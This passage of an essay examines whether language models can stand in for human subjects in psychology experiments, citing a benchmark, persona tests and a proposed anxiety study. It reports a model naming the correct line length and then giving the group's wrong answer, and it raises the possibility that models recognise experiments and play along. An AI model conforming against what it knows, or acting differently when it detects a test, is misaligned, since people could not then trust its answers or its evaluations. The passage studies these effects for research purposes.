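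Psychiatrists have long judged animal models partly by whether the animal's behaviour resembles the disorder and whether it improves with treatments that help people. Schulz and Scheuber argue that these tests are not enough for a language model, because text can predict both the behaviour and the response to a written treatment. Researchers instead need to show that the model's behaviour has the same explanation as people's. This is in some ways easier than with animals, because researchers can copy a model exactly, record all the text it is given and change its internal activity.

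Wekenborg told Nautilus that the sadness prompt made the model report sadness but not disgust or anger. This makes a general shift towards negative answers less likely. But any reader of a sad text would expect the same result, so it doesn't show whether training text explains the model's answers either.

Interviewers and audiences often ask Wekenborg whether a model might just recognise the experiment and play along. She says this is possible, but "it changes the output, and that's the important thing". For some purposes she is right. If a stressed doctor's messages made a hospital's AI system give worse advice, patients would be at risk whatever the reason. But a psychologist can't use a changed output to learn how anxiety or its treatment works.

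Wekenborg also argues that a model with "all the knowledge of humanity" should be able to predict how a depressed person will react to a treatment. This is a reasonable argument for using models to make forecasts, but it assumes the model has learned the answer from text. She imagines that developers might one day have to show that a new therapy works on models before testing it on people. Her team plans to start by comparing the results of known therapies in models and people, which is the right check. Even if models pass it, they may do worse with a truly new therapy, because their training text contains little about how people respond to it.

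### Naming the experiment or hiding it

Another way to look for extrapolation is to vary how easily a model can recognise an experiment. A benchmark released in August 2026 does this with five classic psychology experiments. Some prompts name the experiment, and others present it as a routine task. Each prompt uses either the textbook content or invented content with the same structure.

One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's study of conformity. A participant has the easy task of saying which of several lines matches another in length, but first hears everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about a third of the time. With the textbook version and no persona, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the group's answer in 0% of trials when the prompt omitted the experiment's name and in 83.3% when the prompt included it. In some responses,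 the model stated the correct length but then chose the group's answer.

The hidden version suggests that gpt-oss-120B was doing what participants in that experiment are known for, although it conformed at more than twice the human rate. A researcher who used only the named version might conclude instead that the model is highly sensitive to social pressure. When the developers replaced the lines with strings of symbols, naming the experiment produced conformity in only 39.2% of trials, so part of the effect depended on familiar content. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in any of these conditions.

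The name may also have acted as an instruction, since "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity". The developers could test this by giving the model the name of a different experiment, but they have not yet done so.

Their other results show that a model does not automatically reproduce every effect described in its training text. People are more willing to continue with a failing project if they have already invested in it. Textbooks describe this sunk cost effect at length, yet gpt-oss-120B showed essentially none of it, even when the prompt named it.

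The model showed a framing effect when the prompt named the effect. People show this effect when they prefer a safe option if the outcomes are described as gains and a gamble if they are described as losses. The model's effect was larger with an invented scenario (79 percentage points) than with the textbook one (62 points), which memory of the published figures can't easily explain. The model may instead have learned how framing experiments usually turn out, though the comparison rests on a single scenario of each kind. It isn't obvious in advance what a model will extrapolate, so it would be useful to measure what other models predict.

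The developers also tested one-sentence personas. The agreeable persona was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony, while the disagreeable one was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing. The disagreeable persona never went along with the group, which is unsurprising because its description is close to an instruction not to.

In a further experiment, another agent made a burdensome request of the model, either after doing it a favour or without doing one. The model agreed every time when given the agreeable persona and almost never when given the disagreeable one, whether or not it had received a favour. The persona's effect was so strong that it left no room for the favour to make a difference.

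The benchmark covers agreeableness, not anxiety, but an anxious persona could easily cause the same problem. It occurred with Tak and colleagues' fear prompt, when the model rejected every gamble with a possible loss.

### A test for anxiety

Researchers could run a better test of anxiety by first giving several hundred people the STICSA and a new decision task, then keeping the results private until they had tested the models. The result should also be hard to guess, like Fan and colleagues' finding about bodily anxiety and exploration, though that finding may already be in the models' training text.

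The persona prompt should share no words with the task or the questionnaire. To suggest a lot of bodily anxiety, it could describe a woman who gave up coffee, sits near the exit in cinemas and always carries a bottle of water. The comparison prompt would describe a calm person in similar detail. Neither prompt would mention fear, worry, risk or uncertainty. Before the test, researchers could ask people to estimate each character's STICSA score, to check that the descriptions suggest the intended levels of anxiety.

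Different words can still express the same idea, so the test would also need forecasts. A few psychologists and models from other developers would read the descriptions and the task, then predict how anxious and calm people's choices would differ. The forecasting models should be at least as capable as the model under study. Otherwise, the model under study might outperform them only because it extrapolates better from text.

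| Do the forecasts match people? | What does the persona do? | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Matches people | The model is useful for forecasting, but text could explain the match |
| Yes | Does not match people | The model did not make good use of the description |
| No | Matches the forecasts | The model is probably extrapolating from text |
| No | Matches people | Extrapolation is less likely, and the model's internal activity is worth studying |
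| No | Matches neither | The persona is a poor stand-in for anxious people on this task |

If the model matched people where the forecasts had failed, researchers could then compare theories of anxiety. Suppose one theory is that anxious people overestimate the chance of a bad outcome, and another is that they judge the chance correctly but mind the loss more. Telling everyone the exact odds should remove the difference between anxious and calm people if the first theory is right, but not if the second is. The researchers would need forecasts for this step too, because a match that other models could predict would not favour either theory.

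Researchers could also run the test without describing an anxious person to the model. Before the decision task, one copy of the model could play a game in which losses come without warning, while an identical copy plays a game with the same losses but a warning before each one. This would be an attempt to produce state anxiety, so researchers should compare the copies with people who have played the same two games. They could use forecasting models to predict, from the record of each game, how it would affect people's later choices.
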